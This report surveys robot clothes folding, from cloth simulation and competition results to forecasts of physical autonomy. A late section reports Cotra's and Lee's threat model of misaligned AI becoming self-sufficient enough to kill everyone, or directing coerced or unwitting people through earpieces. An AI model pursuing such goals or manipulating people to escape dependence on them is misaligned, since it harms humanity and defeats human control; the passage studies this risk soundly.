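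The interval between updates has to be tiny because fabric strongly resists stretching, so a small error in a point's position produces a large force. *FoldNet++* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) updated its simulated T-shirts every 0.8 milliseconds. Each robot action lasted 0.2 seconds, or 250 updates, so a demonstration of about 300 actions took about 75,000 updates.

Fabric hardly resists bending, which causes a different problem. The length at which a strip of cloth begins to sag noticeably under its own weight is roughly

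$$\ell = \left(\frac{B}{\rho g}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $B$ is the bending stiffness and $\rho$ the mass per square metre. With Chen and colleagues' values of $7\times10^{-7}$ newton-metres and 0.2 kg per square metre, $\ell$ is about 7 mm. Cloth like this can form folds less than a centimetre across, and a mesh whose points are several centimetres apart can't represent them.

Gripping is harder still, because a real gripper holds fabric by friction on a layer less than a millimetre thick. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by attaching to the gripper every cloth point within a small box around the fingertips. RoboUniverse's rules forbid attaching objects to the robot's hand, so its towels depend on simulated friction. That is more realistic in principle but leaves more room for error.

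Small errors then build up because each state is the starting point for the next. Suppose the simulated hem starts 1 mm from the real one and each move multiplies the gap by 1.5. After the seven moves in Chen and colleagues' folding routine, the gap is $1.5^7$, or about 17 mm. If each move doubles it, the gap reaches 128 mm. Wrinkles make this worse because a tiny difference can decide whether a fold buckles left or right.

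Errors also build up with real cloth. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) traces failed towel folds to slight differences in grip, slipping fabric and local wrinkles. A policy that looks at the cloth again after every move can correct some of these errors, so it doesn't need a simulator that predicts the whole sequence correctly.

### Training a policy in simulation

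For FoldNet++ (September 2026), Chen and colleagues generated 120,000 demonstrations with 1,000 simulated T-shirts and six kinds of robot, using 96 graphics cards for a week. Hand-written rules, rather than a person, controlled the robots. The rules used the position of every part of the shirt at each moment, which no camera can capture.

For example, the rules allowed a grasp only if all the fabric within 2 cm of the chosen point would also lie within 8 cm of it on a flat shirt. This kept the gripper from pinching both sleeves at once. The team also added deliberate errors, such as a missed grasp, so that the demonstrations would include recoveries. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the movements from camera images alone.

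The resulting policies folded real T-shirts that were not in their training data, starting from a crumpled heap, in over 90% of attempts. Like SpeedFolding's, most of these rates come from only 15 trials, so they are just as uncertain. In a separate test of ten attempts, the policy trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded nine times, while one trained only on 1,000 real demonstrations succeeded twice. The results cover only T-shirts and one style of folding.

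The main policy started from π0, which had already been trained on real laundry. But a version whose action expert was trained from scratch also did well, as did a network with only 269 million parameters. A robot with enough relevant practice doesn't need a large general model to fold a T-shirt.

The LeHome Challenge 2026, a folding competition at the ICRA conference, shows how fragile transfer from simulation can be. The simulation round used long- and short-sleeved tops, long trousers and shorts, all of which started flat. The organisers planned to scan real children's clothes into the simulator because the small robot arms could not reach across adult sizes (LeHome Challenge, 2025). A fold passed only if certain points on the garment ended up close enough together and others far enough apart.

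Ilia Larchenko, an independent researcher, won that round against 61 other teams with a score of 79.6%. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a policy that practised for thousands of episodes and learned to predict its own chance of success. Scores ranged from 70% on short-sleeved tops to 93.5% on shorts. The competition ran in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, as RoboUniverse does, so the result shows that a policy can fold that simulator's cloth after months of training. But Larchenko also saw garments slip out of the gripper when the policy was not really at fault.

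Teams scored higher on their own tests than on the official one. Ahmad, DeBoer and colleagues, who came 54th, measured 55.2% for their best model but scored 40.0% on the leaderboard.

Larchenko's policy did not work on a real robot without further training. It had learned to rely on details of the simulated images that no person would notice. Its success in simulation dropped sharply when he shrank the images in two steps instead of one, an almost invisible change. He spent about a week retraining it, mostly on real recordings and corrections, and came second in the real-world final with 865 points out of 1,080.

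The team that won the real-world final placed sixth in simulation, and the team that placed second in simulation finished sixth in the final. For the six teams with published final scores, the rank correlation between the two rounds is 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The simulated ranking did not predict the real one, though six teams are too few to prove much and all had time to retrain before the final.

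Robot policies also struggle with simulated cloth when trained on few demonstrations. In *FabricBench* (2026), a set of simulated fabric tasks, policies learned each task from 200 demonstrations. The best averaged 77% across all tasks, but none folded a T-shirt successfully in more than 36% of attempts. The policies rarely recovered after a fold went wrong.

### What would change the answer

Progress in general AI has so far improved cloth handling only slightly. The best explanation is that general models lack the skill of judging from a picture how many layers of cloth lie under a point, where the free edge is, and what will happen when the gripper pulls. Folding a shirt requires this skill, and models learn little of it from text and code. People have it, and a small network can learn it from simulated practice, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still choose to grip a shirt by the tip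 of the sleeve.

That is a narrower obstacle than a general inability to handle soft objects, and a future model could overcome it quickly. The test in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* would be an easy way to check for this, because the model only has to choose points on a picture and a human score already exists for comparison. If a new model matched the human score on that test, I would expect its cloth scores on RoboUniverse to jump too.

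A repeated test on real cloth would be more convincing. GPT-6 Astra Pro's nine successes out of ten are the strongest sign of progress, but they come from one flat towel and a lenient criterion. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5 was tested. With crumpled garments and a stricter check, about 65 attempts per model would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 36% to 60%.

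General models may also improve cloth handling without controlling a robot themselves. RPG raised its success rate on 22 simulated tasks from 28.6% to 95.0% by having AI agents rewrite its tools, although seven of the 11 remaining failures involved towels. Chen and colleagues needed one day to write folding rules for shorts, a kind of programming that current models do well. Models that write such rules, build the simulators and run the training could speed up the development of capable robots, even while they remain poor at folding towels themselves.

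## Is folding clothes a good guide to other physical work?

Sunday calls folding laundry "a concentrated version of the broader challenge" that homes pose to robots. Sceptics answer that it is among the gentlest jobs for a robot. The evidence suggests that folding is a fairly good guide to what robots can learn from data, but a much poorer guide to how soon people can let them work unsupervised where mistakes are expensive.

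### What folding shares with other work

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Fung argues in The Conversation that a basket of laundry would be a better test of everyday usefulness, because a sprinter's route is known in advance and the track doesn't change. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) similarly reports that humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

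Much of what makes folding hard is also found in other manual jobs. A mechanic rarely finds two worn machines in the same condition, and the failed part may be hidden behind a panel, as a sleeve may be hidden under the body of a shirt. Cooks and electricians use one hand to hold something steady while the other works on it, as a folding robot does. Folding also takes a couple of minutes, long enough for an early slip to spoil later steps unless the robot detects it.

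The training recipe of flow matching, action chunks and human corrections works on any recorded movement, not just folding cloth. The Robot Report lists six jobs that Generalist taught its GEN-1 model: folding T-shirts, packing blocks, folding boxes, packing phones, sorting car parts into kits and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. GEN-1 serviced more than 200 vacuum cleaners in a row, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate at about 98%.

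Rivière and Denain cite a broader comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. A fine-tuned pretrained model matched or beat single-task policies on nearly all the tasks. This is good evidence that the approach carries over from one job to another. But Generalist's six jobs resemble folding in ways that make them easy, since the robot works at a bench and a dropped block does no harm.

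Transfer between robots is a separate problem. Fung points out that engineers can't install a physical skill like an app, because a fixed arm can reach forward freely while a humanoid has to shift its hips and feet to stay upright. Physical Intelligence achieved 80% success at folding T-shirts on arms that had supplied no folding data, which shows that some skills transfer, at least between two pairs of fixed arms.

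### Why folding is easier than most of it

The roboticist Ayanna Howard, quoted by 凤凰网, considers folding a relatively safe way to bring robots into homes because a robot that drops a garment by mistake usually does no damage. In the same report, Matei Ciocarlie of Columbia University calls the home the ultimate unstructured environment, with furniture, pets and children in the way. A folding robot avoids most of these obstacles if people bring the clothes to it.

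Towels and T-shirts also need little force at the wrist, Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the 2025 post that set the first Robot Olympics tasks. The robot can pinch, lift and spread the fabric, and check its grip visually. He judged that robots at the time were accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for a T-shirt. Folding is not urgent either, so Rivière and Denain allowed a folding robot up to ten times as long as a person takes.

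A simple calculation shows how much the cost of failure matters. Suppose a successful attempt saves work worth $V$, and a failed one costs $C$ in clearing up, damage or injury. Leaving aside the price of the robot, a success rate of $p$ is worth having if

$$pV > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{C}{V+C}$$

If a robot folds a shirt badly, someone refolds it, so $C$ is about the same as $V$ and any success rate above 50% is useful. If a cooking mistake spoils a dinner worth 20 times the labour that the robot saves, the threshold is 95%. If helping a patient out of bed saves $5 of a carer's time and a fall costs $50,000, the threshold is 99.99%. These amounts are illustrative, and money is a poor measure of injuries such as a broken hip.

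At Sunday's 99.1% success rate, a robot would be worth using on tasks where a failure does up to about 110 times as much harm as a success does good, or 55 times at the lower end of the rate's interval. Plenty of housework meets that condition, but much care work doesn't.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several families of factory robot, made the best-known case against current training methods in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He starts with the three great successes of learning from raw data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each, he argues, engineers first turned the raw signal into a form suited to human perception.

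Speech systems cut sound into frames about 25 milliseconds long and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems look for the same patterns everywhere in a grid of pixels, a design modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start from written words, which people invented to carry meaning across distance and time.

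People have long been able to record and replay sound and pictures, but they have no comparable way to do the same for touch. Human hands depend on touch. According to research Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took about four times as long.

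Brooks concludes that companies training humanoids on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong data. He also doubts that their policies learn the right thing, because they turn sensor readings directly into movements, whereas he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

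Sunday's folding result doesn't refute him, because Brooks quotes Holson's passage on towels and T-shirts with approval. The better reply comes from the Robot Olympics, in which Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of Holson's 15 tasks within months without any sense of force. Holson's explanation in Scientific American is that a camera on the wrist shows how the rubber fingers and the object bend, and the policy infers the force from that. For a springy fingertip the relation is

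$$F = kx$$

where $x$ is how far the fingertip bends and $k$ is its stiffness. If it gives one millimetre per newton, a camera that can resolve 0.2 mm can detect a change of about 0.2 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 grams.

Judging force from camera images works only when something bends in view. A steel spanner on a seized bolt hardly moves as the force climbs, until the bolt turns or its head shears off. In a reply to a reader, Brooks gave the example of finding the right object in the inner pocket of a bag by feel. Speed is another limit. For his second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson chose several tasks that require speed or strength, such as catching a thrown egg and driving a nail flush with the wood. When he wrote the second list, four tasks from the first were still unclaimed, including the dress shirt and the orange.

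The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because, as one reader objected, the woman had spent her life learning to use her fingertips before she lost the feeling in them, while a robot that never had touch might learn to rely on other signals from the start. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that he was ruling out only ordinary cameras on their own, and that the law clerk's dexterity is far from what factory work and nursing require. The robots' results fit a narrower version of his view, that cameras are enough for light work in plain sight but success falls as the work becomes stiffer, faster or hidden.

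### Goldberg on the 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, doesn't doubt that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. His question is when. The Robot Report says that technology leaders including Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect humanoids to become surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, published in Science Robotics, gives three steps for thinking that too soon:

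1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model.
2. A robot needs video combined with motion commands, and the largest such dataset that he knew of held about one year of recordings. Teams of people and robots had collected it in a little under a year.
3. At that rate, a dataset on the scale of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect.

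Goldberg argues that two shortcuts, simulation and online video, are inadequate. Robots can learn to walk and fly in simulation, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators model inaccurately. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover finger movements from it precisely enough.

The rate of data collection has changed a great deal. The half a million hours that Generalist used for GEN-1 come to about 57 years of continuous recording. In late 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours each week, or 59 years of recordings per calendar year. At that pace, reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years, but if collection doubled every year, it would take 11.

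These recordings come from people wearing sensors while they work, a source of data that Goldberg doesn't consider in his essay. Sunday shares his pessimism about steering robots by hand, which it says would take decades to yield enough data for a general-purpose robot. The company instead collects data with sensor gloves that cost about $200.

The 100,000-year figure also measures the text used to train language models, not the data a robot needs. Results on folding suggest that one skill needs far less. Midea's policy reached 92.5% on four kinds of garment after 5,000 hours of pretraining, or about seven months of recordings, though it also benefited from the earlier training of its vision-language model.

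Neither reply settles how the total data needed grows with the number of skills. Holson says that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data, turning days of collection into weeks or months. The total stays manageable if later skills can reuse most of the data from earlier ones, as Sunday expects. But if each skill needs its own months of practice, as folding did for ACT-2, Goldberg's gap will close slowly whatever the hourly rate.

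Goldberg's doubts about simulation also seem to apply less to clothes than they might to other objects. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on simulated shirts that folded real ones in over 90% of attempts. But a shirt that lands a centimetre off is still folded, while in Goldberg's example an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

His remedy is to put robots to work early, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and to learn from the data they collect. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years of robot data. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour and need people to help. Folding robots could supply data in the same way. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months. But the Tsinghua group found in 2024 that extra demonstrations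 in one place soon stop helping, so a model would probably learn more from a hundred varied homes than from a hotel laundry with far more towels.

### Epoch AI's five grades

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks for Epoch AI, based on the best robot available for each. Their criteria were reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a robot could handle new objects and places.

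| Grade | What it requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects precisely, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting parcels on a conveyor belt |
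| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work for real in a limited area or role | Delivering food, transporting a person inside a building |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking varied items in warehouses, underwater inspection |

Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck and advise readers to assume there is none unless a test shows it. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers have fine-tuned for one task in one setting. Limited transfer explains why laundry and cooking, both household jobs, are two grades apart. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, while no robot had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations. In furniture assembly, the closest attempt was a Berkeley robot that held one type of plank in place while a person drove the screws.

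Robots generally do well where the setting is controlled or the task tolerates error. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Folding clothes at home meets only the second condition, because a shirt tolerates error but a bedroom is uncontrolled.

Laundry has since moved up a grade, as Sunday's trial in 20 families' homes fits the definition of a pilot. Production would require proof that the service is profitable for the full range of clothes. Robots also now handle garments commercially outside laundry. *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026) reports that the robots are sorting returned clothes in Germany and Poland, which Sereact's chief executive calls the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics.

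Other grades have not changed. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has since filled some of the gaps that Rivière and Denain found in cooking and taking out the rubbish, but it hasn't done either job from start to finish. Figure's 67% success rate at making beds in 30 rented homes strengthens the evidence on tidying, but those were tests rather than a deployment.

Whether robots were already sorting parcels depends on how the task is defined. Rivière and Denain's version required turning parcels to expose the barcode and spreading out soft packages, and they knew of no deployed robot that did this. But Ambi's machines had sorted parcels commercially for years.

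Warehouse handling was already in production and has kept growing. *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports a current pace of about 800,000 boxes a week. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. At Stretch's pace, a 99% success rate would mean about 8,000 failed boxes a week, and 99.9% would mean about 800.

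### Five kinds of work compared

The entries below are judgements about typical cases, and a particular job can differ.

| Work | Can the robot undo an error? | Force | Time pressure | Danger to people | Variety of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | Almost always | Low | None | Low | High in homes, but the robot can stay in one spot |
| Cooking | Often not, once food burns or a cut goes wrong | Low to moderate | High | Heat, knives, unsafe food | High, because kitchens differ |
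| Wiring | Usually, unless a pin bends or a wrong connection destroys a part | Low, but it matters at the socket | Low | Low in electronics, high with mains power | Low on a production line, high in buildings |
| Machine repair | Sometimes, but a stripped thread or snapped clip is permanent | Often high | Depends on what the stoppage costs | Moderate, including after a faulty repair | High, with many models and kinds of wear |
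| Care of people | Often not | High, and it must be gentle | High when someone loses balance | Highest | High, and every person differs |

Wiring on a production line is the closest to folding, which fits CATL's claim of 99% success in plugging connectors into battery packs. Wiring inside a wall or a crowded PC case is harder because sockets are hidden and there is little room to move. Machine repair varies even more from job to job. Generalist's vacuum-cleaner result comes from repeatedly servicing vacuums at one station, whereas a repair technician may get a model they have never seen, with a rusted screw and a missing part.

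Care work differs from folding in every column. Carers help people stand, wash, use the toilet and get in and out of bed. Brooks argues that two-legged robots are not yet safe enough to be near people. When they start to tip, they move their legs hard and fast to keep their balance, which can injure anyone in the way.

Larger robots are more dangerous when they fall. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, so toppling releases sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, which is too far away for it to help anyone into bed. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head because it doesn't fall over when it loses power, but the robot would still have to lift a frail person without hurting them.

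### How long driverless cars took

Holson uses Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google, to show how long it can take to turn a good demonstration into a product. Its cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024, 15 years later. The gap is 11 years if measured to 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix. Goldberg notes that remote operators still guide the cars through unfamiliar situations, and Brooks says the meaning of "self-driving" has quietly changed to allow for this.

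Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of proving that a rare failure is rare. If a system fails with probability $f$ on each attempt, the chance of $n$ attempts without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $f$, a tester needs this to fall to 5%, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

Showing that a robot fails on fewer than one shirt in 100 takes about 300 folds without a failure, or 12 hours at the speed of Sunday's robot. Showing that a robot drops fewer than one patient in 10,000 takes 30,000 lifts without a fall, each with a person standing by. If a patient falls, the engineers have to fix the cause and start much of the count again.

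Sunday went from its July test to families' homes in a few months because a bad fold does so little harm that the company didn't first have to prove failures were extremely rare. A robot that cooks, rewires a house or lifts a patient would follow a path closer to that of self-driving cars, with a long period in which a person watches every attempt.

Driving is harder than household work in some ways and easier in others, so the comparison is imperfect. Most household work is less dangerous than driving at speed among other people, and developers can now start from pretrained models that nobody had in 2009. But driving is a single job, controlled by steering, accelerating and braking. According to Sunday, Tesla needed a decade to gather enough data for real progress, even with millions of cars sending it data every day. Nobody yet has millions of robots doing repairs, cooking or care.

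## When do forecasters expect physical autonomy, and how much should folding change their dates?

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without human labour within ten years. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, expects it to take about 50. The success of folding robots is a good reason to expect robots to do light work that tolerates mistakes sooner, but a weak reason to expect AI systems to sustain themselves sooner. Researchers have also forecast when robots would fold laundry, and the date in the oldest of those forecasts has now arrived.

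### Researchers' dates for laundry

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In mid-2016, they asked these researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, including "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee."

Thirty people answered the laundry question. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and others gave the chance of success by certain years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 5.6 years, in early 2022.

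Later surveys gave later dates. In 2019 very few people answered a laundry question for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The median among three of them was five years to even odds, or 2024. Grace's group repeated the original wording in 2022, and the median answer was 2027. In the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, with around 250 estimates per task, the laundry date moved by less than a year, which could easily be chance.

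In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked respondents when each task would be "feasible". A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to, whether or not any would choose to.

### Quality and speed, scored separately

The 2016 date was too early. A shop worker handles every garment in the shop, but in 2022 SpeedFolding, one of the best research systems, succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold a T-shirt it had not trained on, and only after a user had supplied the shirt's outline.

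By 2026 robots had come much closer on quality. In Sunday's July test, 73% of attempts ended in a flawless fold and 97.5% in a fold with at most one flaw. Nobody has graded shop workers on the same scale, so it is unclear whether the median worker does better. Shops fold for display, which favours a strict standard, but Sunday's robot started from a crumpled pile, while a shop worker often refolds a jumper that a customer has just opened. Sunday could settle this easily by having its annotators grade videos of shop workers folding the same garments.

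Robots are further from matching a shop worker's speed. Grace and colleagues didn't specify how fast a shop worker folds, so the last two columns below assume 30 or 60 seconds for a T-shirt. The Dyna figure comes from Rivière and Denain, who report that the company's improved model folds roughly 40 shirts an hour.

| Robot | Starting point | Time per shirt | Against a 30-second worker | Against a 60-second worker |
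|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ACT-2 | Crumpled pile | 2:15 | 4.5 times as long | 2.3 times as long |
| Dyna's DYNA-1i | Not stated | About 1:30 | 3 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Fleet-trained π0 | Already flat, familiar shirts | About 0:40 | 1.3 times as long | Faster |

A robot can fold a familiar T-shirt about as fast as a person if the shirt already lies flat. With varied clothes, robots take two to five times as long as a person. Even with uniform napkins and towels, Dyna and Gobano report only 60% and 68% of human speed.

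The 2022 survey's date of 2027 could still be right, because "feasible" requires only that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year. Physical Intelligence's RECAP method more than doubled hourly output on mixed laundry. Two such doublings would cut Sunday's time per T-shirt to 34 seconds, if quality held up and the arms could safely move that fast.

### Why the first date was wrong

The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to fold laundry about four years before it could write a good high-school history essay. The opposite happened. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander counted essay writing as achieved that year and laundry folding as still out of reach. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* compared the survey's forecasts with progress after five and a half years, and found that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected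 in text generation and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no detailed model of the problem and picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. He compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always place transformative AI about 30 years away. The laundry forecasts fit his suspicion well, since by his figures the median respondent put that milestone 5.5 years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022. Across all 32 milestones, the typical forecast date moved three years later over the same six years.

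Forecasts of robotics have also erred in the other direction. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that his Robot Olympics tasks were partly a prediction of what robots would soon be able to do, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, though its policies succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average. Holson's tasks required a robot to succeed only once, whereas the laundry question required human quality and speed. Robots have tended to pass the first kind of test earlier than forecast and the second kind later, so a forecast means little unless it specifies what counts as success.

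Small changes in wording matter for the same reason. Alexander's list gives the laundry milestone as folding "as well as the best humans". That sets a higher standard than the median shop worker and drops the speed requirement, so a robot could meet one version but not the other.

### Brooks's dates and the prediction markets

Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated technology predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every New Year since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He retired the original tables in mid-2026 because, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, few dated events remained and many things had gone in directions nobody expected.

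He will keep scoring a newer set, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which runs to 1 January 2036 and includes humanoid robots. His essay on dexterity predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, which means after September 2035. Folding robots provide little evidence for or against this prediction, because Dyna's and Gobano's machines are fixed to one station and Sunday has yet to show that its home service makes money.

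Prediction markets cover nearer dates. On Manifold, where people trade forecasts with play money, the market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% by December 2025.

Some fall was to be expected, because a year had passed without such a robot. If the chance of success is the same in every year, the probability of success within $T$ years is

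$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

where $\lambda$ is the yearly rate. A 67% chance over five years implies a rate of about 0.22, which gives 59% over the remaining four. The market fell ten points further than that, so traders had become more pessimistic during 2025. Both figures predate ACT-2 and Figure's test in 30 homes, and neither shows how traders reacted to them.

A video can easily move a market's price. In another market, on whether humanoid robots will be able to fold laundry by 2030, one trader bought shares after a demonstration by Figure's first robot and pushed the price from 62% to 66%.

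For care work, the closest question on the forecasting site Metaculus is *When will there be a robot available for sale*, which asks when the public will be able to buy a robot that changes a baby's nappy reliably and safely without help. In October 2024 the median forecast was June 2040, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2033 to 2060, but only 17 people had answered. Changing a nappy is a much better test of autonomy than folding a T-shirt because it combines a deformable object with a moving child.

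### Forecasts of broad autonomy, and what each one means

In its surveys, Grace's group also asked researchers about all human work at once. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions included physical work, and for both the group told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them.

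In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that all tasks could be automated by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations could be by 2116. The 2022 dates were 2060 and 2164. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. One possibility is that people notice more obstacles when they have just thought about particular jobs, such as surgery.

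The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When people were asked in what year there would be a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task, they gave dates about 17 years away. When others were asked for the probability by fixed years, their answers implied 34 years. Forecasters should therefore treat the survey dates as very rough.

Cotra's milestone, self-sufficient AI, is more concrete. It requires AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. The AI systems would have to mine quartz, refine silicon, make chips and repair power lines. Cotra considers this a late milestone and says weaker ones may matter more for policy.

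| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold traders, December 2025 | A reliable, general household robot | 49% before 2030 |
| Brooks | First profitable use of humanoids with minimal dexterity | After September 2035 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within ten years |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | A robot on sale that changes nappies | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every task | Even odds by 2047 |
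| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years away, under 10% within 20 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |

Broad physical autonomy is easier than any of the last four entries, except perhaps the nappy robot, because it doesn't require machines to beat people at every task or run a chip industry alone. Anyone who accepts a date for one of the other three should expect broad physical autonomy earlier.

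### What Cotra and Lee assume

Cotra bases her forecast on the expectation that companies will automate physical and software work at the same time, and that AI systems will become much more intelligent in general. She thinks the main limit on today's humanoids is their control software rather than their bodies, and believes the same was true of self-driving cars. She also sees a route that bypasses robots, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory research towards small, self-replicating, partly biological machines.

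Lee accepts that software might be good enough within ten years, but he has doubts about robot bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body works for decades. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He also expects specialised machines to stay cheaper than humanoids for most tasks, with people doing the last 1% of the work, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor.

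He supports this with the example of Starship, a delivery company whose wheeled robots bring lunch along pavements. Six years before the debate, he saw them working well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere, although he doesn't think they needed a technical breakthrough.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

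Folding gives some support to each side. Recordings of people at work pass on skills that nobody can put into words, such as how to find a hem by shaking a shirt. But people fold shirts all the time, so companies can record thousands of hours of folding, while a fault that occurs once every five years in one chip-making machine leaves almost nothing to record.

### Why researchers on AI risk follow this date

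Some researchers worry that AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human ones and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Cotra argues that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone, since otherwise they would soon lose their power, chips and repairs. A system that still depends on human labor has to keep enough people alive and cooperating.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the systems running. She would like somebody to map every step in making and powering AI, count the people involved and track the number over time.

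Lee doubts that thousands would ever be enough, because mines, forests and telephone poles are scattered across the world. A robot that does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile still needs a person there for the rest. He thinks AI systems could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes people would refuse.

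That possibility weakens the protection that comes from AI needing human hands. People can refuse only if they know what they are contributing to, and someone paid to follow instructions through an earpiece may not know. A system could also do serious damage while it still depends on people, especially if it doesn't plan to outlast them. The date when AI stops needing human hands is therefore best treated as the loss of one important limit, since danger could begin earlier.

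Folding clothes does little to change Cotra's count, because data centres don't depend on that skill. Progress on related skills would change the count more. For example, CATL's robots push flexible cables into battery packs, which is the sort of work that goes into making and maintaining power equipment.

### What folding reveals about each part of a timeline

The date of physical autonomy depends on the training method, the data each task needs, reliability, robot production, law and public trust. Folding is informative about the training method and data needs, somewhat informative about reliability, and almost uninformative about the rest.

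The training results favour Cotra's view that software has limited robots more than hardware has, at least for light work. The fleet experiment eliminated most failures at folding flat T-shirts without changing the kind of robot. Midea's and Physical Intelligence's policies also show that one training method can cover several garments and many other chores. This doesn't refute Lee, since folding a T-shirt takes little finger dexterity. But he says that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs, and that a rapid rise in the number of these humanoids would change his mind.

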